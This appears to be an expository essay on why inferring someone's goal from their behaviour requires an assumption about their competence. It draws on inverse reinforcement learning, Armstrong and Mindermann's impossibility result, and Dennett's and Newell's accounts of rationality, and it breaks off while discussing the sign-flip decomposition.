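# Why inferring a goal from behaviour requires assuming the demonstrator is good at pursuing it

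## One piece of behaviour and three possible goals

Goal inference is the attempt to work out from behaviour what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve. Economists use it to estimate buyers' preferences from their purchases, and engineers use it when they want a robot to take over a task that people can demonstrate but cannot write down. Philosophers of mind ask what justifies it. They all face the same difficulty, because behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how well they pursue it, and the observer sees only the combined result.

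Every morning a woman walks to a fork in the road and turns left. The left road leads to a bakery, and the right road, which she has never taken, leads to a gym.

She might want to go to the bakery and know the way, which is the obvious explanation. She might instead want to go to the gym but take the wrong turn every time, perhaps because she has the map backwards, or because she resolves each evening to exercise but gives in to the smell of bread the next morning. Or she might want neither and turn left out of habit, having long forgotten why she first did it.

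All three explanations fit every morning so far and predict the same thing for tomorrow. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know where she will be at eight o'clock, but it matters to a friend who wants to help her. If she wants the bakery, the friend can show her a shortcut to it. If she wants the gym, that shortcut makes things worse, and a signpost or company on the other road would help more. If she walks from habit, neither kind of help will do much good, and the friend should probably ask her what she would like to do with her mornings.

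Most people would guess the bakery, and they would probably be right. But their guess depends on things they already believe about people that aren't in the list of left turns, for instance that adults seldom fail to find the same building for months on end.

### Separating the goal from the skill

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out a vocabulary that keeps the two ingredients apart. The woman is the demonstrator, the person or system whose behaviour an observer watches to infer its goal. Her policy is the rule for what she does in every situation. At the fork the rule is "left", though a policy can also involve chance, such as going left on nine mornings out of ten. A reward function states a goal numerically by giving a score to each action in each situation.

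Something has to connect the scores to the walking. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the planner: a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Everything about the woman's competence belongs there, including her sense of direction, her willpower and her false beliefs. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, then $p(R) = \pi$, and any pair of planner and reward function that satisfies this equation is a decomposition of the policy. The walk to the bakery has at least these:

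| Explanation | Score for left | Score for right | Planner | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the bakery | 1 | 0 | takes the higher-scoring turn | left |
| She wants the gym | 0 | 1 | takes the lower-scoring turn | left |
| She walks from habit | 0 | 0 | turns left whatever the scores | left |

The planner in the bottom row is a crude model of psychology, because most habits once served a purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a planner "indifferent" because it returns the same policy for every reward function. The fork is one instance of a general result. They proved that if we assume nothing about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy.

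An observer therefore has to fill in the planner column before inferring the scores from the left turn. The planner that the observer assumes is called the behavioural model, and it is a guess about the woman's actual planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a full account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so in practice the guess is always a simplification.

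### Choices that unfold over time

At the fork the woman makes one choice and arrives. Most behaviour has consequences that come later, and the standard way to describe it is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, such as being at home, at the fork or at the bakery, and a set of actions, such as turning left or right. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action: left at the fork leads to the bakery almost surely, and less surely on days with roadworks. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there. A discount factor between 0 and 1 fixes how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With a starting state and a reward function added, the whole description is

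$$\langle S, A, T, s_0, \gamma, R \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the transition probabilities, $s_0$ the starting state, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $R$ the reward function. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is optimal if it takes only actions that make this total as large as possible.

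The discount factor, $\gamma$, can change what an observer should infer from a left turn. Suppose a pastry is worth 1 point immediately and a gym session is worth 2 points a week later. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per day, the session is worth $2 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.96, and the best turn is left. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the session is worth about 1.40 and the best turn is right. So a perfectly competent woman who gives the gym twice as many points as the pastry may still go to the bakery every day. An observer who overestimates her patience will conclude that she cares less about the gym than she does, even with a correct judgement of her skill.

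### What inverse reinforcement learning computes

In reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" in an MDP. The observer supplies a policy (or a sample of walks to estimate one from), a description of the environment and a behavioural model. The computation returns reward functions that would have produced that policy if the behavioural model were true.

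If the woman at the fork always takes a best action, and all the consequences are immediate, then left scores at least as high as right, and every reward function with that property fits. In some of these she adores pastry, and in others she mildly prefers it. One gives zero to everything, which fits because it makes every action a best action. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, this empty reward function solves every IRL problem. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to prefer, among the reward functions that fit, one that puts the observed policy as far ahead of the alternatives as possible. Assuming that she chooses well therefore rules out the gym in the table above, but ruling out indifference requires a further preference among reward functions.

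Imitation learning copies behaviour directly by learning which action goes with which situation, without inferring a goal, but it can fail when the situation changes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. Replaying an expert's path would not work, because the traffic is different each time. Writing the goal down by hand is no easier, since a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could put weights on these, even though both could drive. They regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the bakery moves to the right-hand road, a robot that copied the woman's turn will walk to an empty shop, while one that correctly learned she wanted bread will turn right.

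Economists have a similar motive. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside the older econometric methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, and gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past data contained almost no evidence of how Danes would behave under a lower one, and a model that copied existing behaviour could not have predicted it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners wanted and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

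The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is similar to the fork example. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Like the woman's friend, a route recommender has a record of where people went and has to produce advice that serves them.

How much it matters that the inferred goal is the true one depends on the use. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward function, provided that this function is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. The method may never recover the reward function, but that matters little if the aim is to reproduce a good driver's behaviour. It is useless for the woman who wants to go to the gym, because a robot that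 only matches her performance won't get there either. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), likewise distinguish between cases where the aim is to learn a task from an expert and cases where the aim is to know the rewards. Helping someone is a case of the second kind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), start from the premise that a system must align its values with those of the people around it to be helpful to them.

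### How much competence to assume

An observer might assume only that the woman has some reason for acting, so that her walk serves a goal of hers, well or badly. This rules out habit as an explanation but not the others. Abbeel and Ng assume little more when they describe their expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise a reward function. That is enough for them because they promise only to match the expert.

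A stronger assumption is that she takes a turn she believes will lead to something she wants. This rules out weakness of will, so if she wanted the gym and knew the way, she would go. But she may still want the gym and be wrong about which way it is, so the observer needs to know her beliefs before inferring anything about her goal from the left turn. The models that Rawat and Rust survey also assume something stronger, that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will bring about.

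Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how much the goal we infer from an action depends on the beliefs we assume. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds are heavily against that, but he has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes.

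Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, doesn't require the demonstrator to be consistent. It assumes that any action is possible, but that actions with higher value are more likely. This allows for occasional slips but not for a steady error, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions throw the inference off. If the woman wanted the gym, noisy rationality would make each left turn less likely than a right turn, so thirty left turns in a row would have a probability of less than one in a billion, taking the mornings as independent. The observer will therefore be almost certain that she prefers the bakery. If she actually wants the gym but has the map backwards, each further morning makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

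The strictest assumption is optimality, which means that the demonstrator always takes an action that is best for its reward function. Under this assumption, seeing the woman turn left on a single morning shows that left is at least as good as right. The assumption is also sensitive to a single exception. If she turns right once in a year, an observer who keeps the assumption and thinks her goal has not changed has to conclude that she values the two roads exactly equally, because an optimal policy never takes a worse action.

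These assumptions can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. The woman with the backwards map acts on what she knows every morning but still violates noisy rationality, while a noisily rational woman sometimes takes a turn she knows is worse. Most practical work relies on the more demanding assumptions. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL algorithms assume either optimal behaviour or one of two forms of noisy optimality. They also say that full optimality is often unrealistic, because people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability.

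The claim that inferring a goal requires assuming the demonstrator is good at pursuing it therefore depends on how strong an assumption the inference needs. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that the woman has some reason for her walk, but that isn't enough to tell from her left turn whether she is going to the bakery or the gym. If we instead assume that she always takes the best turn, the inference rests on something false of nearly everyone whose goals are worth inferring.

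## Dennett and Newell: having a goal presupposes rationality

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, and Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, came to much the same view, that we ascribe a goal to something only by treating it as rational. Dennett was a philosopher of mind and Newell a founder of artificial intelligence research, and they approached the question from different directions. If they are right, an observer at the fork cannot establish the woman's goal first and check afterwards how sensibly she pursues it, because the observer must make both judgements together. This gives reasons to doubt that watching her for longer, questioning her or studying her brain would make an assumption about her competence unnecessary.

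### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way is to use the laws of nature to work out the electrical events inside the machine, which he calls the physical stance. This would work in principle, but no human could do the calculation. In practice, people use the physical stance mostly to predict breakdowns, such as that a flooded computer will not respond.

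A player who has the program can instead follow its instructions to work out the next move. This is the design stance, which relies on the machine working as its makers intended. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope was to work out the strongest move open to the machine and expect that one. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The player assumes the computer has certain goals and information, though some of the information may be false, and works out the most rational move given both. If the computer has no information about its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, the player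 shouldn't expect it to exploit that weakness.

Dennett thinks it is a small step from calling these things goals and information to calling them desires and beliefs, and the predictions are the same either way. The same person can also switch between stances, playing against the machine from the intentional stance, redesigning it from the design stance and repairing it from the physical stance.

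The intentional stance requires a stronger assumption than the others. The player has to suppose that the computer is working as its makers intended and that they designed it well. Dennett uses "rationality" here to mean "optimal design relative to a goal", or to several goals with the right weights. This is close to the optimality assumption, and he admits that predictions made with it are precarious. They go wrong if the machine has a weakness, if the player has mistaken its goals, or if the player is worse than the machine at finding good moves.

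Predictions from the intentional stance also tend to be loose. In a typical chess position the rules allow many moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. We often can't use the intentional stance to predict which of these will come next, but we can use it to rule out most of the legal moves.

### The beliefs and desires a system ought to have

In chess the rules supply the goal, but an observer of people or animals has to choose which goals and beliefs to start from. Dennett's basic rule is to ascribe the ones the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.

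For beliefs, this means assuming that someone believes every truth that is relevant to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. We rarely accept a claim of ignorance from someone who was in a position to know. A person who was awake and present while somebody loaded a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that they didn't know it was loaded. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, such as a lie or an illusion, and that explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that they are in a bar, that the thing in front of them is a barstool, and that they seem to see a snake.

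To attribute desires, the observer first assumes that the person wants survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment. The observer then adds whatever the person believes to be good for them or a good means to something else they want. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, much as false beliefs do.

Applied to the fork, these rules make the bakery the obvious answer. A woman who walks there every morning ought to know where both roads lead, and she ought to want breakfast. An observer who prefers to think that she wants the gym and has mixed up the roads must explain how she made that mistake and why nothing has corrected it since.

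Finally, Dennett starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational and revises downward as the evidence requires. The observer supposes at first that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, but in practice needs to check only the implications that matter to the situation.

When a prediction fails, Dennett says, we first look for something the person did not know, or change our estimate of how much they care about one thing or another. We question their rationality only after that. Suppose the woman tells a friend that she is off to the gym and then turns left. The friend first supposes that she has heard the gym is closed, or that she likes bread more than she admits. The friend waits until those explanations fail before considering that she wanted to go to the gym but gave in to the smell of bread. So an observer who revises in this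 order will tend to record a lapse as a preference.

### Why the assumption looks unavoidable

Dennett argues that assuming rationality is necessary for predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires, not just useful. In his 1971 paper, he imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. We predict that it will go to the cheese because we credit it with the belief that there is a cat on the left, the belief that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, and the desire to eat and stay alive. But these ascriptions predict nothing unless we also assume that the mouse is rational enough to put them together. If it could have these beliefs and desires and still walk towards the cat, then the ascriptions would be compatible with any behaviour at all.

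In the same paper, Dennett points out that we need to know what someone wants to infer what they believe, and the reverse. A man standing under a tree gives us evidence that he thinks it is raining, provided that he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry, provided that he thinks the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. Asking the woman at the fork where she is going leads to the same regress. Dennett thinks we escape it because, in general and over the long run, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Without that assumption, interpreting each new piece of evidence depends on another unknown belief or desire.

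Donald Davidson discussed a similar problem with language in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Someone trying to understand an unknown language can observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and when. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, so each observation involves two unknowns. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity: the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, and works out the meanings from there. He thought interpretation could not start without this assumption. The observer at the fork similarly assumes that the woman is competent in order to infer her goal.

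The strategy also works. *True Believers* imagines a Martian, who can predict events only by tracking particles, competing with an ordinary human. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone who is about to bring his boss home to dinner to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. It would find the human's success baffling.

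Dennett says that when a creature falls far short of rationality, the exceptions make predictions from the intentional stance more and more cumbersome, until the observer drops the assumption of rationality and goes back to the design stance. The observer then no longer has a use for beliefs and desires. If the woman turns left from habit, whatever the two roads offer her, she is a mechanism that turns left, and she has no goal at the fork for an observer to infer. The case where she wants the gym but always gets the turn wrong is harder, because it combines a definite goal with a complete failure to pursue it. Dennett allows for this only if the failure is an exception in a life that otherwise makes sense.

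### A law of behaviour with no "best" in it

Newell presented his version in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits and voltages, up to logic that works on bits, and then to programs that work on symbols. Newell proposed a further level above the program, the knowledge level, which describes a system only by what it knows and what it wants. People talk this way all the time. In one of his examples, somebody waiting at a restaurant says that a friend knows where the place is and promised to come, so it is odd that she hasn't arrived.

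Newell's agent has a body that can act, some knowledge and a set of goals, which are states of affairs it strives to bring about. He connects these with a single law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. He points out that physics also has global laws of this kind, such as Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path. But Fermat's principle is defined by an extreme, whereas Newell says his own has no built-in "notion of optimal or best".

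"Selects" has a technical meaning here. A selected action joins a set of candidates, and the agent then does something from that set. Newell adds two auxiliary principles to say what the set contains. If several actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects all of them, since they are equally good for attaining that goal. If the agent has several goals, it keeps only the actions that serve all of them at once:

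$$\text{selected set} = \{\text{actions that attain } G_1\} \cap \{\text{actions that attain } G_2\}.$$

Suppose the woman wants bread and can get to the bakery by the left road or by a footpath. Both routes are in the selected set, and the principle favours neither. If she also wants to post a letter and the only postbox is on the left road, the footpath is ruled out and we can predict she will take the road. A general wish to save effort would be another goal that narrows the set in the same way. Newell therefore explains efficient behaviour by adding a goal, whereas Dennett includes efficiency in what he means by rationality.

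If she wants bread and also wants to go to the gym, but has time for only one, no action serves both goals and the set is empty. Newell says we can then add preferences between goals. Where outcomes are uncertain, we can add expected values or a rule that limits the worst loss. Decision theorists and economists had already developed this approach extensively, but he doesn't think it leads to a principle that always determines the action. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she has to signal to her lover which one to open. We could know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to say which door she chose. Newell accepts this and calls the knowledge level radically incomplete.

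In a footnote, Newell considers giving the agent a complete set of preferences that fixes its choice in every possible situation, so that the theory would always yield an action. He thinks this abandons the enterprise, because the preferences would specify the choices directly, whereas his principle was meant to explain a choice by what the agent knows about how to reach its goal. This bears directly on inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function that scores every action in every situation can be such a set of preferences. It may reproduce the woman's left turn simply by giving a high score to turning left, with bread playing no part in the score.

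Newell's definition of knowledge is equally unusual: it is whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He takes this to mean that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is obviously false of people. He replies that the knowledge level is an approximation. It is bad at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, but good at predicting that they can find their own bedroom. But since he defines knowledge through the principle, an observer can't use the agent's knowledge as independent evidence that the principle holds.

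### Whether the goals are really there

Newell says that goals and knowledge exist apart from the observer who ascribes them. In his view, computer levels reflect the physical world and are not merely points of view, because we can't apply them at will. Anything with mass can be described by its mass, but most arbitrary electronic circuits don't implement any logic, so having a logic level is a fact about a particular circuit. Having a knowledge level would likewise be a fact about the woman, and Newell presents the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

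Dennett takes a position between this view and the view that belief is a matter of interpretation. He holds that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that we can discern them only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts behaviour. How well it would predict doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to adopt it. Dennett's Martian, which tracks only particles, misses a real pattern because it can't see that a stockbroker's order would have had the same effect if he had used different words and gestures. The pattern is incomplete, though, and when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want.

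Newell knew Dennett's work and remarked on this difference, but he thought they were describing exactly the same class of systems and that rationality had the same role in both accounts. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, interpret Newell as a pragmatist, for whom a concept's reality depends on its practical effects and on context. This reading would put him closer to Dennett than his own words suggest.

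For someone inferring a goal, the disagreement matters most in the cases where inference is hardest. Suppose that the woman resolves every evening to go to the gym and buys a pastry every morning. If Newell is right, an observer who writes down "wants pastry" may have made a mistake about her. On Dennett's view there may be nothing definite to be mistaken about, even though he insists that in ordinary cases there is. (He does not let observers ascribe goals to just anything. A lectern doesn't count as wanting to stay where it is, because saying so predicts nothing that we didn't already know.)

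### From the action back to the goal

Both accounts are mainly about predicting an agent's actions from its goals and beliefs, whereas goal inference starts with the actions. Newell says that goals are fairly stable and "can be inferred from behavior", but he doesn't explain how. Dennett says that the desires a creature's behaviour manifests are those to which its actions would be appropriate, given its beliefs. That describes the result of a successful inference, but it doesn't guarantee that only one desire will fit.

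Under Newell's principle, if the woman wants bread and knows that the left road leads to the bakery, then left is in her selected set. But we can't work backwards from her left turn to conclude that she wants bread. Newell's rule that agents act from the selected set implies only that, if the set isn't empty, the left turn serves some goal of hers. She knows that turning left takes her to the bakery, keeps her on the sunny side of the street and puts off the start of work. Any of these might be her goal, and the principle doesn't determine which.

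The principle also doesn't rule out that she wants to go to the gym, since she may be wrong about the way there. Even if she knows the way, she may want both the gym and the bread. The selected set is then empty, and Newell's principles don't help until we add preferences. To conclude that she prefers the bakery, we have to assume that she takes whichever turn serves the goal she cares about more. That assumption brings back the notion of "best" that Newell left out.

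Prediction and inference also ask for different kinds of knowledge about her. To predict the woman's turn from her goal, we need to know how she behaves given the goal she has. To infer the goal from the turn, we also need to know how she would behave given the goals she doesn't have. Bayes' rule makes this explicit. If bakery and gym are the only candidates,

$$P(\text{bakery} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{P(\text{left} \mid \text{bakery})\,P(\text{bakery})}{P(\text{left} \mid \text{bakery})\,P(\text{bakery}) + P(\text{left} \mid \text{gym})\,P(\text{gym})}.$$

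Suppose that the two goals start out equally likely, and that she turns left on 95 per cent of mornings if she wants bread. The answer then depends on what she would do if she wanted the gym:

| Chance of turning left if she wants the gym | Probability that she wants the bakery, after one left turn |
|---|---|
| 5% (she is good at getting to gyms) | 95% |
| 60% (she often gives in to the smell of bread) | 61% |
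| 95% (she nearly always gives in) | 50% |

Someone who has correctly guessed that she wants bread will predict her turn equally well in every row. They can't tell from this success which row is true, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she would have behaved with a different goal. Inferring her goal requires the stronger premise that the demonstrator is competent at pursuing the goals we want to rule out, as well as the one we end up ascribing.

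Neither author states the premise in this form. Newell's principle would imply it if it held as a strict law for every goal an agent might have, but he presents it as an approximation that often fails. Dennett's definition of rationality as optimal design relative to a goal doesn't imply it, because a chess program can be superbly designed to win and still be unable to lose on purpose. Dennett's player doesn't face this problem, because everyone at the board knows the aim is to win. If the player had to infer the aim from the moves, an opponent who lost a queen might be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose.

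### Measuring others against ourselves

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that this approach has the wrong starting assumption. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011; first published in 1981) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives Stich the wrong change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him of two cents. If people ordinarily react this way, then Dennett is wrong that we revise beliefs and goals before we question rationality.

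Stich adds that our most ordinary explanations would make no sense if only perfectly rational creatures had beliefs. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he made a slip in a hand calculation, or because he forgot about the asteroid he could see through the window. We understand both explanations easily. The same problem arises with desires. A man with a chocolate allergy knows that one bite will give him painful hives for a week, but he buys the bar and eats it anyway. We readily say that he wanted it, although Stich considers the desire irrational.

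Stich's alternative builds on a remark by the philosopher W. V. Quine. To say what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in their position and ask what we would say. On this view, we measure other people "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". We can easily understand a mistake that we might have made ourselves, and we fail to understand someone only when they go wrong in a way we can't imagine.

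Two of Stich's examples show what this means for inferring goals. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but seeing this required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later, so we can't infer anything about what he wanted from his failure. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light, remembers the instruction and does nothing. If he says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we disbelieve him and look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to act on something their information implied, but we infer a goal only from Otto's failure, because we can't imagine making his mistake ourselves.

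People know they are bad at adding up change and at walking past a bakery on the way to exercise without stopping. An observer who follows Stich will therefore take the gym explanation more seriously than one who starts from perfect rationality, and will need more evidence before concluding that the bakery was the goal. But this observer still has a behavioural model, which is their own competence, including their weaknesses.

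In response, Dennett agreed that we learn a good deal about human failings from experience and correct our expectations accordingly, but in a passage that Stich quotes he insisted that all this is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), he discussed imagining oneself in another's place. He wrote that if I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much I know about bridges. He argued that pretending to have someone else's beliefs likewise requires some theory of what people with such beliefs do.

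The comparison is only partly fair, because I can predict another person by letting my own mind produce the answer, without a theory of how it works, and I can't do that for a bridge. Newell described the observer as doing just this, adopting the agent's goals, looking at the same surroundings and seeing what action comes to mind. This method will give the right answer whenever two people share the same weaknesses, whether or not either of them is rational. Stich's account seems the better description of how adults understand each other. It gives little help with a demonstrator unlike the observer, and he accepts that ordinary interpretation falters there. Dennett's method offers some help in such cases, since an observer can ask what the best move for a chess program would be without resembling the program.

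Infants too young to have been taught a theory of rationality provide some evidence about which method people use. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a block in its way to reach a large circle. They repeated the cartoon until the infants lost interest, then removed the block. In one new film the small circle made the same jump over nothing, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which researchers take as a sign of surprise, although they had already seen that movement many times. A second group, who had first watched the circle jump when the block wasn't in its way, showed no such difference.

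The infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal. Newell's basic principle doesn't predict this, because the jump and the straight path both end at the large circle and so are equally acceptable. The result is also a slightly poor fit for Stich's view, since a circle on a screen is not much like a baby, though infants know from their own experience that going around things is inconvenient. The experiment supports Dennett's claim that people start by expecting efficient action. It can't support the claim that they have to, and it doesn't measure how often the expectation leads to the right goal.

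### How much irrationality the view can allow

A modest standard, somewhere between perfect rationality and mere resemblance to it, may be enough. Christopher Cherniak defended such a standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He proposed that someone who has beliefs and desires must carry out some, but not necessarily all, of the actions appropriate to them, and must make some of the sound inferences they allow. He thought that no physical creature, however careful, could be perfectly rational. Checking whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent by writing out a truth table would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton.

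Dennett had already objected to setting a standard below perfection. If a population of poor chess players made on average three illegal moves per game without either side noticing, we would say they were playing chess and making mistakes, not playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. He thought a theory of belief with a permitted level of error would confuse what people get away with and the norm they follow. He also saw no principled way to choose the level.

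This is a good objection to redefining belief, but it matters little to someone who only wants to estimate a goal. A spectator can expect about three illegal moves per game without proposing to change the rules of chess. Similarly, observers at the fork may agree that a woman who wants to go to the gym ought to go there, and still ask how often people like her manage it. Dennett would reply that the spectator has moved to the design stance, but the spectator still uses the ordinary aim of chess to make sense of the legal moves.

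A more serious difficulty with Cherniak's standard is that it excludes so little. If people need to take only some of the actions that suit their goals, a woman who wants to go to the gym can turn left every morning for a year and still meet the standard, as long as she acts sensibly elsewhere. An observer who assumes no more than this has to consider what she does away from the fork. If she pays for a gym membership, packs her sports shoes each evening and swears when she notices where she has ended up, then wanting the gym begins to explain her behaviour better than wanting bread does, even though she has never turned right.

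## The proof that behaviour does not separate goals from competence

A friend who has seen the woman's gym membership and packed sports shoes could go on watching her forever and still be unable to rule out a single goal without assuming something about how she turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor. The proof takes one line and is hard to dispute. Its consequences are more contentious, particularly the claim that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here, though it helps with similar problems elsewhere in science.

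### An observer with nothing left to see

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the woman's whole policy, and lacks only the reward function. The policy includes what she would do in situations that never arise, such as a morning when a sign at the fork says that the bakery has moved to the right-hand road. It also covers packing shoes, swearing and answering questions, since these are actions too.

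Such an observer can predict everything she does, so watching her for another year would add nothing. The failure to separate her goals from her competence therefore can't come from a shortage of data, and real observers, who see far less, face it too.

The set-up also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that reward functions give scores between −1 and 1, and that the woman always does the same thing in the same state. The last assumption excludes almost anything that learns from experience, but they say their results hold without it.

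Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

Since $R$ could be anything, the policy rules out no reward function. The woman may want bread, or exercise, or to avoid bread. The policy rules out only planners that would not return it for any reward function, such as one that always turns right. The observer therefore learns only which reward functions fit which planners. For example, if the woman is good at getting where she wants to go, she wants the bakery, and if she gets every turn wrong, she wants the gym.

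Economists had reached a related conclusion by the 1990s. Rawat and Rust explain that a person's behaviour depends on their rewards, their patience and their beliefs about the effects of their actions, but that these three can't be determined from behaviour without further restrictions, even if the person always takes the action they think is best. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also drops the assumption that the person always takes that action.

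### Perfect predictions from useless explanations

The woman's goals clearly affect what she does, but excluding planners that ignore the reward function leaves others that are no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three decompositions of any policy that fit it perfectly but plainly fail to capture what the person wants, which is why they call these decompositions degenerate.

The indifferent decomposition uses the planner from the proof and pairs it with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy decomposition uses a planner that takes whichever action has the highest score now, without regard to what follows, and pairs it with the reward function

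$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function awards a point for doing what the woman does in each situation, so the greedy planner does the same. In the anti-greedy decomposition, the planner takes the lowest-scoring action, and the reward function, $-R_\pi$, deducts a point for doing what she does.

At a single fork, the greedy decomposition looks just like the ordinary explanation, since "wants bread" and "wants to turn left" both assign a 1 to the left turn. The two differ when the observer considers the rest of her behaviour, for example if she miscounts her change every Friday, when the bakery is busy.

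| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | Friday's miscounted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every action | returns her policy whatever the scores | she had no goal, so it isn't a mistake |
| Greedy | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | takes the highest-scoring action | she wanted to miscount |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | takes the lowest-scoring action | she wanted to do anything else, as always |

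All of these decompositions predict her behaviour without error. If she would turn right on the morning of the sign, $R_\pi$ awards its point for turning right that morning. Each contains a complete copy of her policy, so no experiment on her could distinguish it from the ordinary explanation that she wants bread and is bad at sums in a hurry.

This limits how useful Dennett's test of a good interpretation is to someone who wants to help. The essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett's observer treats a system as rational to predict it, whereas a helper wants to find a person's preferences to satisfy them. A perfect record of prediction is enough for the observer, but the helper also needs to know which part of the prediction came from the goal.

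An observer could recognise the three degenerate decompositions and throw them out. It is harder to get rid of the sign flip, because it starts from a sensible explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The minus signs cancel, so whenever a planner and a reward function fit the policy, their opposites fit it too.

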